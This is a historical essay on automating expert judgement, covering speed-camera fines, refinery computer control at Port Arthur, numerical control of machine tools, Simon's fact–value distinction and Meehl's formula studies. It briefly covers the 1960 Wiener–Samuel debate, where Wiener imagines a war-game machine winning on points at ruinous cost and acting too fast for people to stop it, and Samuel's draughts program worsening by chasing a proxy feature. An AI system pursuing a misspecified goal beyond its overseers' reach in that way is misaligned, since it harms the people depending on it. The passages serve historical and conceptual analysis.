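# Automating Expert Judgement: Expert Systems, Industrial Control and the Line Between Procedures and Value-Laden Choices

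## Replacing or supporting people, and what counts as a value-laden choice

Automating expert judgement means building machines to do, or help with, work that people had done using their training and experience. Engineers began in the 1940s with the work of operators in refineries and factories. An operator runs a machine or industrial process, by hand or from a control room. From the 1960s, artificial intelligence researchers took up the work of doctors, chemists and other experts. "Expert" is a looser term than "operator" and covers anyone whose trained judgement in a narrow field other people rely on. Over roughly the same decades, government agencies computerised many of their officials' decisions.

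The people who built these machines had two aims, replacement and decision support. Replacement means designing a machine to do a person's task so that the person is no longer needed for it. Decision support means designing a machine to inform or check a person who still makes the decision. The hardware can be nearly identical. A police officer's radar gun is decision support, because the officer reads the number and then decides whether to stop the car. A similar sensor replaces the officer when it is fixed to a pole and connected to a computer that sends out fines.

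The distinction between supporting and replacing people depends heavily on what it means to say that a person "still makes the decision". *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a study of Dutch public agencies, describes officials who allocated student grants. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. This was decision support on paper, though it is hard to say what the officials were still deciding.

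Much of the later argument concerns expert systems, which are programs that reason from a store of facts and rules taken from human experts in a narrow field. Most of the rules have an if-then form, and a separate part of the program applies them to the facts of a case to draw conclusions. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, is probably the best-known example. An expert system can replace people or support them, depending on whether a person reviews its conclusions and has the time and standing to reject them. Expert systems are also unusually useful for studying judgement, because their builders have to write down the expert's knowledge. Anyone can then read a rule and ask whether it states a fact about the world or a preference among outcomes.

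### Three distinctions

A procedure is a task whose steps and standard of success someone can state in advance, such as adding up a column of figures. A value-laden choice is one whose right answer depends on how one ranks or weighs outcomes, as well as on facts. For example, two people who agree on every relevant fact may still disagree about whether to spend a sum of money on building a hospital or a school.

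Discretion is the authority to choose among several lawful or acceptable outcomes in a particular case. It is easy to confuse with making a value-laden choice, but it depends on a person's position rather than on the question being decided. A clerk who applies a fixed scale of fines has no discretion, though whoever wrote the scale made a value-laden choice. A technician may have full discretion over which of two equally good gauges to read, even though that choice doesn't involve values.

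Disputes about automation tend to run three distinctions together.

One distinction is between what people can write down as rules and tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, describe automation as encoding a worker's skill as a series of simple and repetitive steps. Tacit knowledge gets in the way of this, and they quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". They also report that studies of workplaces have repeatedly found that workers, managers and even executives do more than their instructions prescribe. If that is right, an engineer who automates the written job description automates only part of the job. But what can be automated without being written down changes with the techniques available. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues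 acknowledge, machine learning, in which a program derives its own model from examples, can capture procedures that people find very hard to describe.

Another distinction is between finding the means to a given end and choosing the end. Suppose a road authority wants to cut deaths on a stretch of road by a fifth at the lowest cost. Whether cameras, a lower speed limit or a new barrier would achieve this is a question about means, and evidence can settle much of it. Crash statistics alone cannot settle how much travel time drivers should give up for each death avoided, because that is a question about ends. But what counts as an end depends on a person's role. The person who calibrates the camera takes the speed limit as given, while the road authority treats it as a means to safety that can be revised.

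Testing whether a program matches a good judge on a set of past cases measures what it can do. Whether people should give it the job also depends on who answers for its mistakes, whether the person affected can contest the result, and whether people accept being judged by a program. Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist, based his case against some uses of computers on a related contrast between deciding and choosing.

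None of these distinctions can substitute for another. An experienced officer may be able to judge a car's speed by eye without being able to explain how, and this tacit skill involves no choice about ends. A scale of fines can be written on one sheet of paper, yet every row is value-laden. Confusing the distinctions does harm when a sceptic claims that no program could ever handle some difficult judgement, an engineer builds one that does, and everyone then talks as if the engineer had also shown that the program should be in charge. Equally, a program's failure today is not by itself a good reason to keep people in the job forever.

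### A speeding fine

Speeding looks like one of the easiest parts of the law to automate because in many places it is a strict liability offence, so a driver can be liable regardless of what they knew or intended. Enforcement still involves several tasks, which Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, split into surveillance, analysis and action. They point out that an agency can automate any of these and leave the rest to people. For a single fine, it is more useful to separate measuring the speed, setting the penalty, and deciding whether to excuse a driver who was rushing to hospital.

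Measuring a vehicle's speed is a procedure however the term is defined. The goal is fixed, an engineer can state in advance how accurate the measurement must be, and a machine does the job better than an officer guessing from the roadside. Few people would object to automating it.

The difficulty starts at the next step, counting offences. Hartzog, Conti and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed data from a car on an hour-long commute and had each independently write a program to issue mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Hartzog and colleagues say a typical driver could get over 500 tickets on a one-hour trip. The programmers could not determine from the data whether twenty consecutive readings over the limit made one offence or twenty,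 or whether to forgive a car that hills had pushed over the limit while its cruise control was set correctly. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports another difference, between enforcing the letter of the law and enforcing its intent, which would tolerate minor infractions.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem that speeding is hard to reduce to rules. The programmers had no legal training, and a legislature could close much of the gap by defining an offence as, for example, one unbroken stretch above the limit. The experiment does show fairly well that somebody has to choose the definition, and that a programmer will if nobody with authority does. Robohub reports that when the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all said no except one, who said yes if she could build in a backdoor exception for herself.

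Practical Ethics distinguishes two possible complaints about such a program. It may get a fact wrong, or it may be inadequate because some discretion would be preferable. A better sensor fixes the factual error, but it doesn't help a driver ticketed for going 1 km/h over the limit on a downhill stretch.

Setting the penalty falls on different sides of the three lines. It need not rely on tacit knowledge, because a scale of fines is a list of numbers. But the amounts depend on how much weight the law gives to deterrence, retribution and raising revenue, which can conflict. Setting the penalty therefore involves two tasks, choosing the scale and looking up a case in it, and only the lookup is a procedure.

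The Netherlands has enforced speed limits both with and without case-by-case judgement. Bovens and Zouridis write that until 1990, a patrol officer who stopped a speeding driver could settle for a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. If the officer wrote a ticket and the driver did not pay, the case went to a public prosecutor, who usually proposed a higher sum but could lower it or drop the case, and then to a court. Under the system introduced that year, cameras recorded the violation and a central agency's computers turned the data into a fine without anyone looking at it. Driving 15 km/h over the limit carried a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. Whoever wrote the scale of fines had still weighed severity against leniency, but only once, and no one who handled an ordinary case afterwards had any discretion.

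Whether this was an improvement depends much more on what people value than on how well the machine looks up a number. People who care most about equal treatment will probably prefer the cameras, because prejudice enters through the officer's impression of the driver, and Bovens and Zouridis accept that an official's biases could no longer affect the fine. People who care most about fitting the penalty to the case will probably prefer the old system, in which a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing had some hope that the prosecutor would reduce the fine. The new law did not permit such reductions.

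The driver rushing to hospital is the hard case, but rules cover more of it than one might expect. Many crimes allow a defence of necessity, which applies when someone broke the law to avoid a harm more serious than the one the law aims to prevent. Hartzog and colleagues give it as a possible justification for speeding with someone who needs urgent care. The test is value-laden because it compares harms, yet officials have turned part of it into a checklist. In *Special circumstances*, its guidance for people contesting fines in the Australian state of New South Wales, Revenue NSW accepts a medical emergency only if someone in the vehicle faced an immediate threat and needed urgent medical help. The driver has to send proof, such as an ambulance record or hospital admission forms. Revenue NSW is unlikely to be lenient with a driver who was on the way to somebody else's emergency.

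A program could do a fair amount of this. It could compare the time on an admission form with the time of the offence, and it could reject a claim from a parent who was rushing to a child hurt at school. The second rule rests on a judgement, perhaps that an ambulance would serve the child better or that such a trip does not justify the danger. Revenue NSW also balances each claim against the possible effect on other road users' safety, but it does not quantify this balance, so a reviewer has to weigh one person's need against a risk to strangers.

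Bayside City Council's *How to request an infringement review* lists "exceptional circumstances" among the grounds for reviewing a fine under the law of neighbouring Victoria. It describes these as verifiable, unforeseen events outside a person's control that could excuse the conduct, such as a medical emergency. This wording gives a reviewer more discretion than the New South Wales definition does, even though both may apply to the same kind of drive to hospital.

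A human reviewer does not necessarily exercise discretion. CarExpert's *Sydney woman fined for stopping her car while in labour* relays the account of Abby Kernahan, who was 39 weeks pregnant when false labour pains made her pull over in a no-stopping zone for about ten minutes. Revenue NSW told her that this was not a medical emergency and that she still had to pay the $302 fine. A program applying the published definition would probably have given the same answer. If that answer seems wrong, the fault lies in the definition or in how much freedom the reviewer had to depart from it.

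On whether a person should still decide the hospital case, Hartzog and colleagues argue that whenever an agency automates one stage of enforcement, it should keep people involved at another, such as appeals. They point out that designers must fix a program's responses in advance and that empathy is difficult to program, though better technology could weaken these reasons. Another of their reasons does not depend on technology. Legislatures wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be patchy and somewhat lenient, so perfect enforcement by a machine makes such a law harsher than the legislature intended. One could reply that the legislature should then rewrite the law, and that it is odd to protect leniency that depends on not getting caught.

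An agency might have the machine do the measuring and lookup and leave a person to judge excuses. The Dutch system came close to this, since drivers could have a person consider their case by appealing to the public prosecutor. Bovens and Zouridis report that few drivers appealed and that the computer handled the overwhelming majority of cases alone. They also found that the automated work involved choices, because system designers had to decide what vague legal terms would mean in code.

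The difficulty with any plan to automate the routine part of a job and leave the values to people is that the split may not hold in use. Choices may turn up inside the procedure, the person left to make the choice may end up just pressing a button, and the procedure may work only because someone keeps repairing it in ways that nobody wrote down.

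## Removing the operator from factories and refineries, 1945–1965

Industrial control is a good test of whether the routine part of a job can be separated from the choices in it, because engineers had to state in equations what they wanted the machine to achieve. Some people wanted to remove the operator altogether. In November 1946 *Fortune* published "Machines Without Men", in which two Canadians, Eric Leaver and J. J. Brown, argued that wartime electronics had already supplied most of the parts for a factory with no production workers. They proposed standard units for sensing, handling and control that manufacturers could recombine for each product. They also cited as an advantage that machines never get tired or ask for more pay.

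In *Automation* (1952), John Diebold argued that firms should redesign the product and the process around automatic machines, instead of fitting controls to a process designed for human hands. By the mid-1950s, the idea had reached the general press. According to Time's *The Brain Builders*, businessmen expected computers to run any plant "where a process can be reduced to a preset, repetitive system", and unions feared that thousands of workers would lose their jobs. The National Association of Manufacturers had already countered such fears in its pamphlet *Calling All Jobs* (1954), which claimed that better machines and more jobs had come together in industry's history.

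In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared the abilities of people with those of the machines of the day. People seemed better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly and then erasing it completely.

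Designers continued to use Fitts's list for decades to decide which jobs to automate, but it is a poor guide to value-laden choices. Every entry compares the abilities of people and machines, so any entry can go out of date when machines improve, and the one on pattern recognition plainly has. The list includes judgement as just another ability, like hearing. Fitts and his colleagues did not separate judging that a pump is about to fail from judging how much risk of failure to accept. A better machine might take over the first kind of judgement, but the second would still need someone to say how bad a failure would be.

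### Holding a set point

Refineries had automated much of their work before computers arrived. Suppose a furnace has to heat oil to a target temperature, or set point, of 350 °C. An instrument measures the oil at 344 °C, and a controller subtracts the measurement from the set point to get an error of 6 °C. If the controller's gain is 2 per cent of valve travel per degree, it opens the fuel valve beyond its normal position by 12 per cent of its travel. As the oil warms, the error shrinks and the valve moves back. This is closed-loop control, in which the machine measures and adjusts the process without a person acting in between.

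A correction proportional to the error tends to settle slightly off target, because the controller needs some error to hold the valve away from its normal position. Engineers therefore added "reset" action, which keeps pushing for as long as any error remains, and "rate" action, which responds to how fast the error is changing. If *e* is the error, the full correction is

K₁*e* + K₂∫*e* d*t* + K₃ d*e*/d*t*

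and engineers tune the three constants to suit the process. Pneumatic instruments could do all this with compressed air. Nothing in the calculation bears on whether 350 °C is the right temperature.

Operators had to choose the set points, which was hard because conditions kept changing. Raw materials vary, heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose their activity and the weather changes. Phister (1959), in *How To Plan Computer Control*, wrote that a few such disturbances usually mattered in any process and that they changed at least several times a day, sometimes every minute. Each change could move the best set points. Operators could easily read temperatures, pressures and flows, but the company cared about the yield and the rate at which the plant used up catalyst, which nobody could calculate quickly enough by hand. Operators set the plant partly by feel, or tacit knowledge.

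### From advising the operator to driving the valves

The first digital machines to spread through the industry, from 1954, only kept records. Freilich (1959), in *Process Computer Control*, judged that these data loggers rarely paid for themselves, because they had no more effect on the plant's operation than an ordinary chart recorder. Engineers then tried using a computer to calculate yields, production rates and losses while the plant was running. In early 1956 a team from DuPont and the computer maker Burroughs, where Freilich worked, sent about ten measurements from a chemical process at Niagara Falls by telephone line to a computer in Philadelphia, which did these calculations. As far as Freilich knew, this was the first time a digital computer had run in real time with a chemical process.

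With such "operating guides", the operator still made every adjustment. The computer might show that yield was falling, but the operator decided whether to believe it, whether to act, and which set point to move. Because this was only decision support, if the computer broke down, the plant was no worse off than before the computer was installed.

In supervisory control, the computer changed the set points itself, while the ordinary controllers continued to operate the valves. Freilich wrote that the computer had taken the operator's place during normal running. The operator could still override it and handled whatever the program did not cover. The computer could find good set points by solving equations that described the process or by experimenting. To experiment, it changed a variable slightly, waited for the effect and kept the change if results improved. This needed much less theory,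 but in many processes a single change took hours to show its effect, and by then something else might have changed.

People sometimes kept running a plant manually after supervisory control was installed. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011) gives an engineer's recollections of a paper mill where an IBM 1800, a slightly later machine, physically turned the knobs on the control panel, which spooked him. He says that the optimising routines worked, but that he often found the processes under manual control and the computer ended up doing little more than gathering data. This was the reverse of the Dutch grants office, because the computer officially controlled the plant and people kept taking over. One engineer's memory of one mill can't show how common this was.

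In direct digital control the computer replaces the individual controllers and drives the valves. This takes far more computing, because the computer has to sample each measurement often enough to keep the loop stable. By 1964 engineers had broadly agreed on a reading every second for flows, every five seconds for pressures and every ten for temperatures. At those rates a plant with 200 loops needs about 150 readings a second. Monsanto and Bunker-Ramo tried the method on part of an ethylene plant in Texas City. In England, Imperial Chemical Industries had already replaced the analogue controls of a whole soda ash plant with a Ferranti computer in 1962.

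Direct digital control, in which the computer drives the valves, need not take any further decisions away from the operator. The computer can still hold a temperature that a person has typed in. But the operator loses a fallback, since there may no longer be a separate controller to hold the last set point when the computer fails. The big change for the operator's judgement had come earlier, when computers began to change set points instead of recommending them.

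### Port Arthur

Histories usually name Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur, Texas, as the first industrial plant where a digital computer closed the loop. Åström, in *Travels in Process Reality*, dates this to 15 March 1959. The computer was an RW-300, made by Ramo-Wooldridge. Stout and Williams (1995), in *Pioneering work in the field of computer process control*, write that the concepts were fairly well established by the early 1950s. The industry then had to wait for small, reliable and reasonably cheap computers, and for a company willing to promote them.

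Sources disagree about what the unit did. A correspondent in *Your Letters*, from the automation engineers' society ISA, says it carried out catalytic isomerisation, which rearranges the atoms in a molecule. The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* says it carried out polymerisation, which in a refinery means joining small gas molecules into larger ones suitable for petrol. Nichols, the editor of a refining trade magazine, also says it was a polymerisation unit and puts its capacity at 1,600 barrels a day.

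The unit was very probably a polymerisation unit. Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark's textbook *Computer-Controlled Systems* also identifies it as one, and describes a computer that adjusted the flow of hot water into the unit according to how active the catalyst was. Refiners commonly carried out polymerisation with a phosphoric acid catalyst, which needs a controlled amount of water, whereas water ruins many isomerisation catalysts.

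Åström and Wittenmark give the most useful account of what the system handled: 26 flows, 72 temperatures, three pressures and three chemical compositions. Besides adjusting the water, the computer kept the reactor pressure as low as it could, divided the incoming feed among five reactors, and calculated how much material to recirculate. Nichols calls this direct digital control, but Freilich, writing within months of the event, puts Port Arthur among the installations where a computer adjusted set points, which would mean ordinary controllers still worked the valves.

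The Computer History Museum reports higher operating efficiency and lower catalyst replacement costs, but gives no figures. Even with figures, it would be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the computer. Phister writes that before such an installation, two to six engineers normally spent four to eight months deriving equations for the process and checking its instruments. Engineers who study a plant for that long will probably find improvements that don't need a computer. Sun Oil based its approach on this idea. According to Freilich, it planned to use computers mainly as portable experimental controllers, find the best way of running a distillation tower, and then install the simplest device that could run it that way.

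Staff still had work to do at a plant under closed-loop control. Phister, director of engineering at the company that made the RW-300, expected people to help with start-up and shutdown and to take over whenever the computer failed. He thought this might happen every couple of months, so operators "must be kept in training" for a job they now seldom did. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge later made this problem famous. Whether operators had to be physically present was a separate matter from computer control. Computers and Automation (1957) had already reported that one man at a desk controlled all of Tidewater's new refinery in Delaware.

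### Choosing what to maximise

A supervisory computer needs a criterion for comparing set points, and the process does not provide one. In *Fitting the Digital Computer Into Process Control*, Phister and Grabbe (1957) have the designers choose an operating objective, such as the highest throughput or the lowest cost of raw materials, before continuing the design. These two objectives can require different set points for the same plant on the same day.

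Phister's plan of 1959 gives the order of work. The first equation that the engineers write is

"profit" = value of products − cost of raw materials − operating costs

He puts "profit" in quotation marks because the equation leaves out fixed costs such as insurance, which don't depend on how the process is run. Next the engineers write down the limits. His example is a reactor that cannot operate above 500 pounds per square inch because of how it is built. They then derive the equations that relate the product to temperatures, flows and so on. He says these equations are the hardest. Once the computer is running, it measures the disturbances, puts them into the equations, and solves for the set points that give the most "profit" within the limits.

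Solving the equations is a procedure, and people had made the value-laden choices before the computer adjusted anything. Suppose, for example, that running the reactors harder makes $400 more petrol a day but wears out $300 more catalyst. Using the "profit" equation, the computer would run them harder. A manager who has to keep the unit going until a planned autumn shutdown may prefer to spare the catalyst, and could add a limit that the computer would follow equally well.

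The value judgement in a safety margin is harder to see because the margin looks like plain engineering. The pressure at which a vessel bursts is a physical fact, but how far below that pressure to operate depends on how much production the owner will give up to make an explosion less likely, and on how much the lives of the people nearby count. The computer receives only the resulting limit, such as 500, without the judgement behind it. Anything that has been given neither a price nor a limit, such as a smell that drifts over the neighbouring streets, does not affect the computer's answer.

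Calling this a choice of values may overstate it, since everyone at Texaco presumably agreed that the refinery should make money, and market prices settled most of the trade-offs. This helps explain why refineries were among the first places where closing the loop worked. The owner had the authority to choose the goal, the goal was easy to put into numbers, and the people inside the firm mostly accepted it. Few of the decisions in later chapters meet all these conditions.

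Phister warned that changes in the market or the plant might force major changes to the control equation, and that engineers should provide an easy way to make them. Engineers and managers, rather than operators, therefore continued to decide what the computer should aim for. An operator who used to favour a gentler setting on a hot afternoon had perhaps been making a small trade-off between output and wear. Once the computer adjusted the settings itself, that trade-off was set by the control equation.

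The procedural part also had gaps. Phister admitted that important factors sometimes went unmeasured because nobody knew they had any effect. He argued that even approximate equations, applied all the time, would do better than an operator's "limited, qualitative understanding". This is plausible, since the computer could respond to every disturbance while an operator might lose interest, but Phister was also selling these systems for $200,000 to $300,000 each. Where nobody could write good equations, as with cement kilns, engineers later had more success by copying the operators' own rules.

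Control computers sold slowly. A trade count in May 1962 put total sales at 159, including 43 for chemical and petroleum plants. *Industrial Process Control* (1963), a computer maker's reprint, described their use as still "surprisingly restricted". Texaco itself did not promise its staff or shareholders a company without people. Its magazine, *The Texaco Star* (1961), ran an article about another of its computers under the heading "Anything it can do you can do better — except add".

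### Machine tools and the control of the shop floor

Metal-cutting factories posed a different problem. In *Some Recent Developments in Digital Control Systems*, Grabbe (1957) points out that a process computer revises its commands as measurements come in, whereas a machine tool following digital instructions has no feedback loop that changes those instructions. All decisions about the part's shape and the cutter's path are therefore on the tape before cutting starts. In the late 1940s, engineers had two ways of putting them there.

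In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape. The machine then replayed the tape to make copies. In numerical control, a programmer in an office calculated the cutter's path from the drawing and produced a tape without anyone machining a part first. John Parsons, a Michigan contractor who made helicopter rotor blades, started the work on numerical control. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it with money from the US Air Force and demonstrated a milling machine in 1952. General Electric and others built working record-playback machines, but industry adopted numerical control instead.

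Noble (2011), in *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, argues that numerical control's victory over record-playback owed much to who would be in charge of the work. With record-playback, management still depended on the machinist, who chose the speeds, the depth of each cut and the order of the steps. Numerical control moved those decisions to an office that management ran. Noble places this in the context of postwar strikes and disputes over the pace of work, and he quotes engineers and managers who said fairly openly that they wanted control. He also stresses that the Air Force paid for much of the development and then bought the machines for its contractors, so numerical control did not simply beat record-playback in an open market.

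The technical argument against record-playback is that it could not do the job the Air Force wanted. It required a machinist to cut the first part, and aircraft designers were asking for large wing panels and curved surfaces that were extremely difficult to cut accurately by hand. Parsons had begun with calculated points along the curve of a rotor blade, so there was no expert movement to record. A recording also ties the job to one cutter and one sequence of moves, so a design change may mean cutting another part by hand, whereas with numerical control a programmer can change the numbers. J. Francis Reintjes, who directed the MIT laboratory, tells the story largely as one of engineering problems in his history, *Numerical Control* (1991).

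A firm that replaces a scarce machinist with a programmer and a cheaper attendant may both save money and gain control, so a manager's remark about wanting control is weak evidence that the firm would have paid extra for it. But the saving was less certain than it looked. Noble reports that castings varied, tools wore down and tapes contained mistakes, so many shops found they still needed someone at the machine who knew how to cut metal and when to step in.

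The technical reply seems strong for aircraft parts but much weaker for ordinary machine shops, which mostly cut simpler shapes and had little use for the Air Force's specifications. Noble argues persuasively that managers cared about control and that public money let them act on that preference. He is less persuasive if he means that record-playback would otherwise have become the standard. Record-playback also would not necessarily have given machinists power. Leaver, who co-wrote "Machines Without Men", helped build an early version in Toronto, and a firm that owned the tape might not need the machinist for the next thousand parts.

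Automating a skill and deciding how to divide the remaining work were separate matters in machining, though they were combined in the refinery. Record-playback recorded the machinist's tacit knowledge directly on tape, so the skilled part of the job could be automated as early as the 1940s. Dividing the remaining work between the office and the shop floor was a value-laden choice, because it depended on how much weight to give to output, wages and a worker's say over the job. That choice was made in the design of the equipment, not by machinists as they cut metal or by a program.

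### Wiener and Samuel on a machine's purposes

At both Port Arthur and MIT, people set the machine's goal. In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel disagreed in *Science* about whether that is enough to keep a machine under human control. Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had named the field of cybernetics, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in May. Samuel, an IBM engineer, replied in September with a paper of the same title, with "A Refutation" added.

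Wiener rejected the belief that a machine cannot escape its maker's control because it does only what its maker put in. His main example was Samuel's draughts program, which had improved with practice until it could beat Samuel. If a program can find moves that its author did not foresee, the author may also fail to foresee where a goal will lead. Speed makes this worse, since a machine may finish acting before anyone has understood what it is doing. Wiener compared the danger to stories about wishes that are granted too literally. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars from games scored on points. It might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including the country's survival. If people cannot interfere once such a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that the purpose they give it is one "which we really desire".

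Samuel replied that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives by following the programmer's rules. He accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or even how it changed them, but only because someone had told it how to proceed. He thought there must always be a gap between carrying out human wishes in ever more elaborate ways and having a will of one's own.

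Much of the disagreement between Samuel and Wiener comes from treating two questions as one: where a machine's purpose comes from, and whether that purpose is the right one. Samuel is convincing on the first question for the machines of 1960. The RW-300 saved catalyst only because people had written the cost of catalyst into its equations. But Wiener's main warning applies even if machines have no will. A refinery computer could follow the "profit" equation perfectly and still do harm if the equation left out something that mattered.

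Samuel's draughts program gives both men some support. According to his 1959 report, the program adjusted the weights it gave to various features of a position, but Samuel himself fixed the weight on having more pieces than the opponent. So the program's aim was his, as he said. But having more pieces is only a stand-in for winning. With long practice the program sometimes got worse at the game, and Samuel had to reset its most heavily weighted feature to zero.

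He could do that because a game of draughts harms nobody and he could look at the weights whenever he liked. A refinery computer was nearly as easy to supervise in 1959. Freilich put the response times that mattered for supervisory control at minutes and hours, and an operator who disliked what the computer was doing could usually switch it off and hold the last settings. Wiener's warning applied to machines that act too quickly for an operator to intervene.

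## Treating decisions as programs, 1947–1971

Refinery engineers wrote one equation for the goal and others for the behaviour of the plant. Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who later helped found artificial intelligence and won the Nobel prize in economics, had already argued that any decision in an organisation could be divided in a similar way. His work on offices was closely connected to his work on computers. *Post-Industrial Engineering* (Mamo, 2011), a history of computing and office work, traces artificial intelligence to attempts to automate routine decisions in large organisations.

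### Factual and value premises

Simon published *Administrative Behavior* in 1947 and kept the original text in the 1997 edition because there was "essentially nothing in it" that he wished to retract. He describes a decision as a conclusion drawn from two kinds of premise: factual premises, which state how the world is or works, and value premises, which state what ought to be. Simonsen's (1994) lecture notes on the book, *Herbert A. Simon*, quote its definitions of values as "ought's, however certain" and facts as "is'es, however conjectural". A wild guess about next summer's rainfall is therefore a factual premise, while the belief that nobody should poison children is a value premise, even though everyone is sure of it.

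One of Simon's examples is a park foreman who must divide his crew's time between cutting grass, planting, mending roads and clearing up. The facts are his budget, his working methods and what each job costs. The values are standards of appearance, cleanliness and recreation, which legislators and the public have set. The foreman can find out by testing whether a cheaper mower cuts the grass as short as the old one, but not how much a neat lawn is worth compared with a clean path.

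Simon took his reason from the logical positivists, philosophers who held that a statement about the world must be testable by observation. People can check a factual premise directly or check something that follows from it. An "ought" describes nothing observable, and facts alone cannot imply one. Simon wrote that a value premise gets its validity from "human fiat". People can still check whether a decision serves the values it started from, and in that limited sense a decision can be correct.

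If factual and value premises can be cleanly separated, an organisation can give the factual work to specialists or machines and leave the values to a legislature or a board. Simon knew that they often cannot be. Most ends are themselves means to something further, and Simonsen reports that Simon conceded that analysing decisions as chains of means and ends "does not achieve a successful separation" of fact from value. He proposed instead that the decision-maker list the alternatives, work out the consequences of each, and then compare those sets of consequences. Values would enter only in the comparison.

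This remedy works less well for people as Simon described them. He argued that nobody can list every alternative or trace every consequence, so people consider only the few factors they regard as most relevant. But deciding what is relevant involves a view about what matters. A foreman who never lists the effect of weedkiller on bees gives the bees no weight, and he does this in the first two steps, which were meant to be factual.

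Critics objected to the separation early. Alfred de Grazia's *Science and values of administration* (1960) argued that an applied science of administration has to begin by assuming some value, so it can be neutral only by stating its goals and agreeing on their weights. Simon could have accepted most of this. Diamantopoulos (2007) goes further and calls a strict separation almost impossible in any administrative or economic decision. That may well be true, but automation requires only that somebody can state the values well enough for the job in hand, as the refinery's owners could. Simon never gave up the basic idea, and he described reason as "a gun for hire" in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983).

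Simon also used "choice" and "decision" interchangeably for any process that narrows many possible actions to one, so a typist's reflex in hitting the right key counts as a decision. Because this definition doesn't require awareness or deliberation, it made it easy to say that a computer decides. Weizenbaum later objected to Simon's usage.

### Programmed and nonprogrammed decisions

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon borrowed the word "program" from computing. A decision is programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and the organisation has a definite procedure for it, such as pricing an ordinary order or reordering office supplies. It is nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel, unstructured and important, and Simon's example was Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day landings. He stressed that these were the ends of a continuum and that most decisions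 lay between them.

Programmed is not the same as value-free, as stock control shows. Suppose a baker has to decide each morning how many cakes to make. By the early 1950s, operations researchers had shown that he should make enough to meet the whole day's demand with probability

*p* = *C*ₛ / (*C*ₛ + *C*ₒ)

where *C*ₛ is the cost of being one cake short and *C*ₒ is the cost of having one left over. If a missed sale costs him $3 and a stale cake costs $1, he should have enough on 75 per cent of days. A hospital can use the same formula for blood platelets, which keep for only a few days. If it judges being a unit short to be 99 times as bad as wasting one, it should have enough 99 per cent of the time. A computer can do this calculation every morning, but someone has to supply the 99, and that number says how bad it is for a patient to go without.

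Klahr and Leavitt, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in about 1966, describe how such numbers become hidden. New tasks usually reach an organisation at the top, in a vague form. Senior people define them and pass them down, and each level makes them more exact. By the time a clerk or a computer can carry them out as fixed steps, the value judgements have become part of the instructions.

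Simon expected machines to take over nonprogrammed decisions too. With Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, he had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic, and then the General Problem Solver, which compared its current state with a goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. Both programs relied on heuristics, which Klahr and Leavitt describe as good but fallible guesses that reduce the possibilities to a manageable number. Simon thought managers' intuition worked in much the same way. But a person set the goal for the General Problem Solver, as with the refinery computer.

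In a 1957 lecture written with Newell, Simon said that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that within "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage and remarks on how much the two men expected to change within about ten years. Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry in a catalogue of AI forecasts, attributes that sentence to *The Shape of Automation* (1965). Others attribute it to the 1960 lectures, which the 1965 book included, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985.

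Both dates proved far too early. Simon and Newell had also predicted a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. In management, Klahr and Leavitt found that computers had changed many routine jobs but had hardly affected those of top managers, and that heuristic programs were still mostly an academic interest. Simon was not discouraged, and told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that he could see "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, a claim that missed deadlines don't refute because it sets no date.

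Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do. By his own theory, a machine that could do any kind of work would still need value premises, which no amount of reasoning skill could provide. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) made the related argument that, as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences.

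### Formulas against experts

Managers' decisions were hard to score, but psychologists had been collecting evidence on a narrower kind of judgement, predicting what would happen to a person. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl, a University of Minnesota psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the information and forms a judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a clerk puts the information into a formula or table derived from past cases.

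One study Meehl reviewed, by Theodore Sarbin, compared counsellors' predictions of the marks of 162 first-year students at Minnesota with those of a formula. The counsellors had interviewed the students and had their test results and background forms. The formula used only rank at school and one aptitude test. For men, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with later marks, compared with 0.35 for the counsellors, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. For women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly they were selected. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

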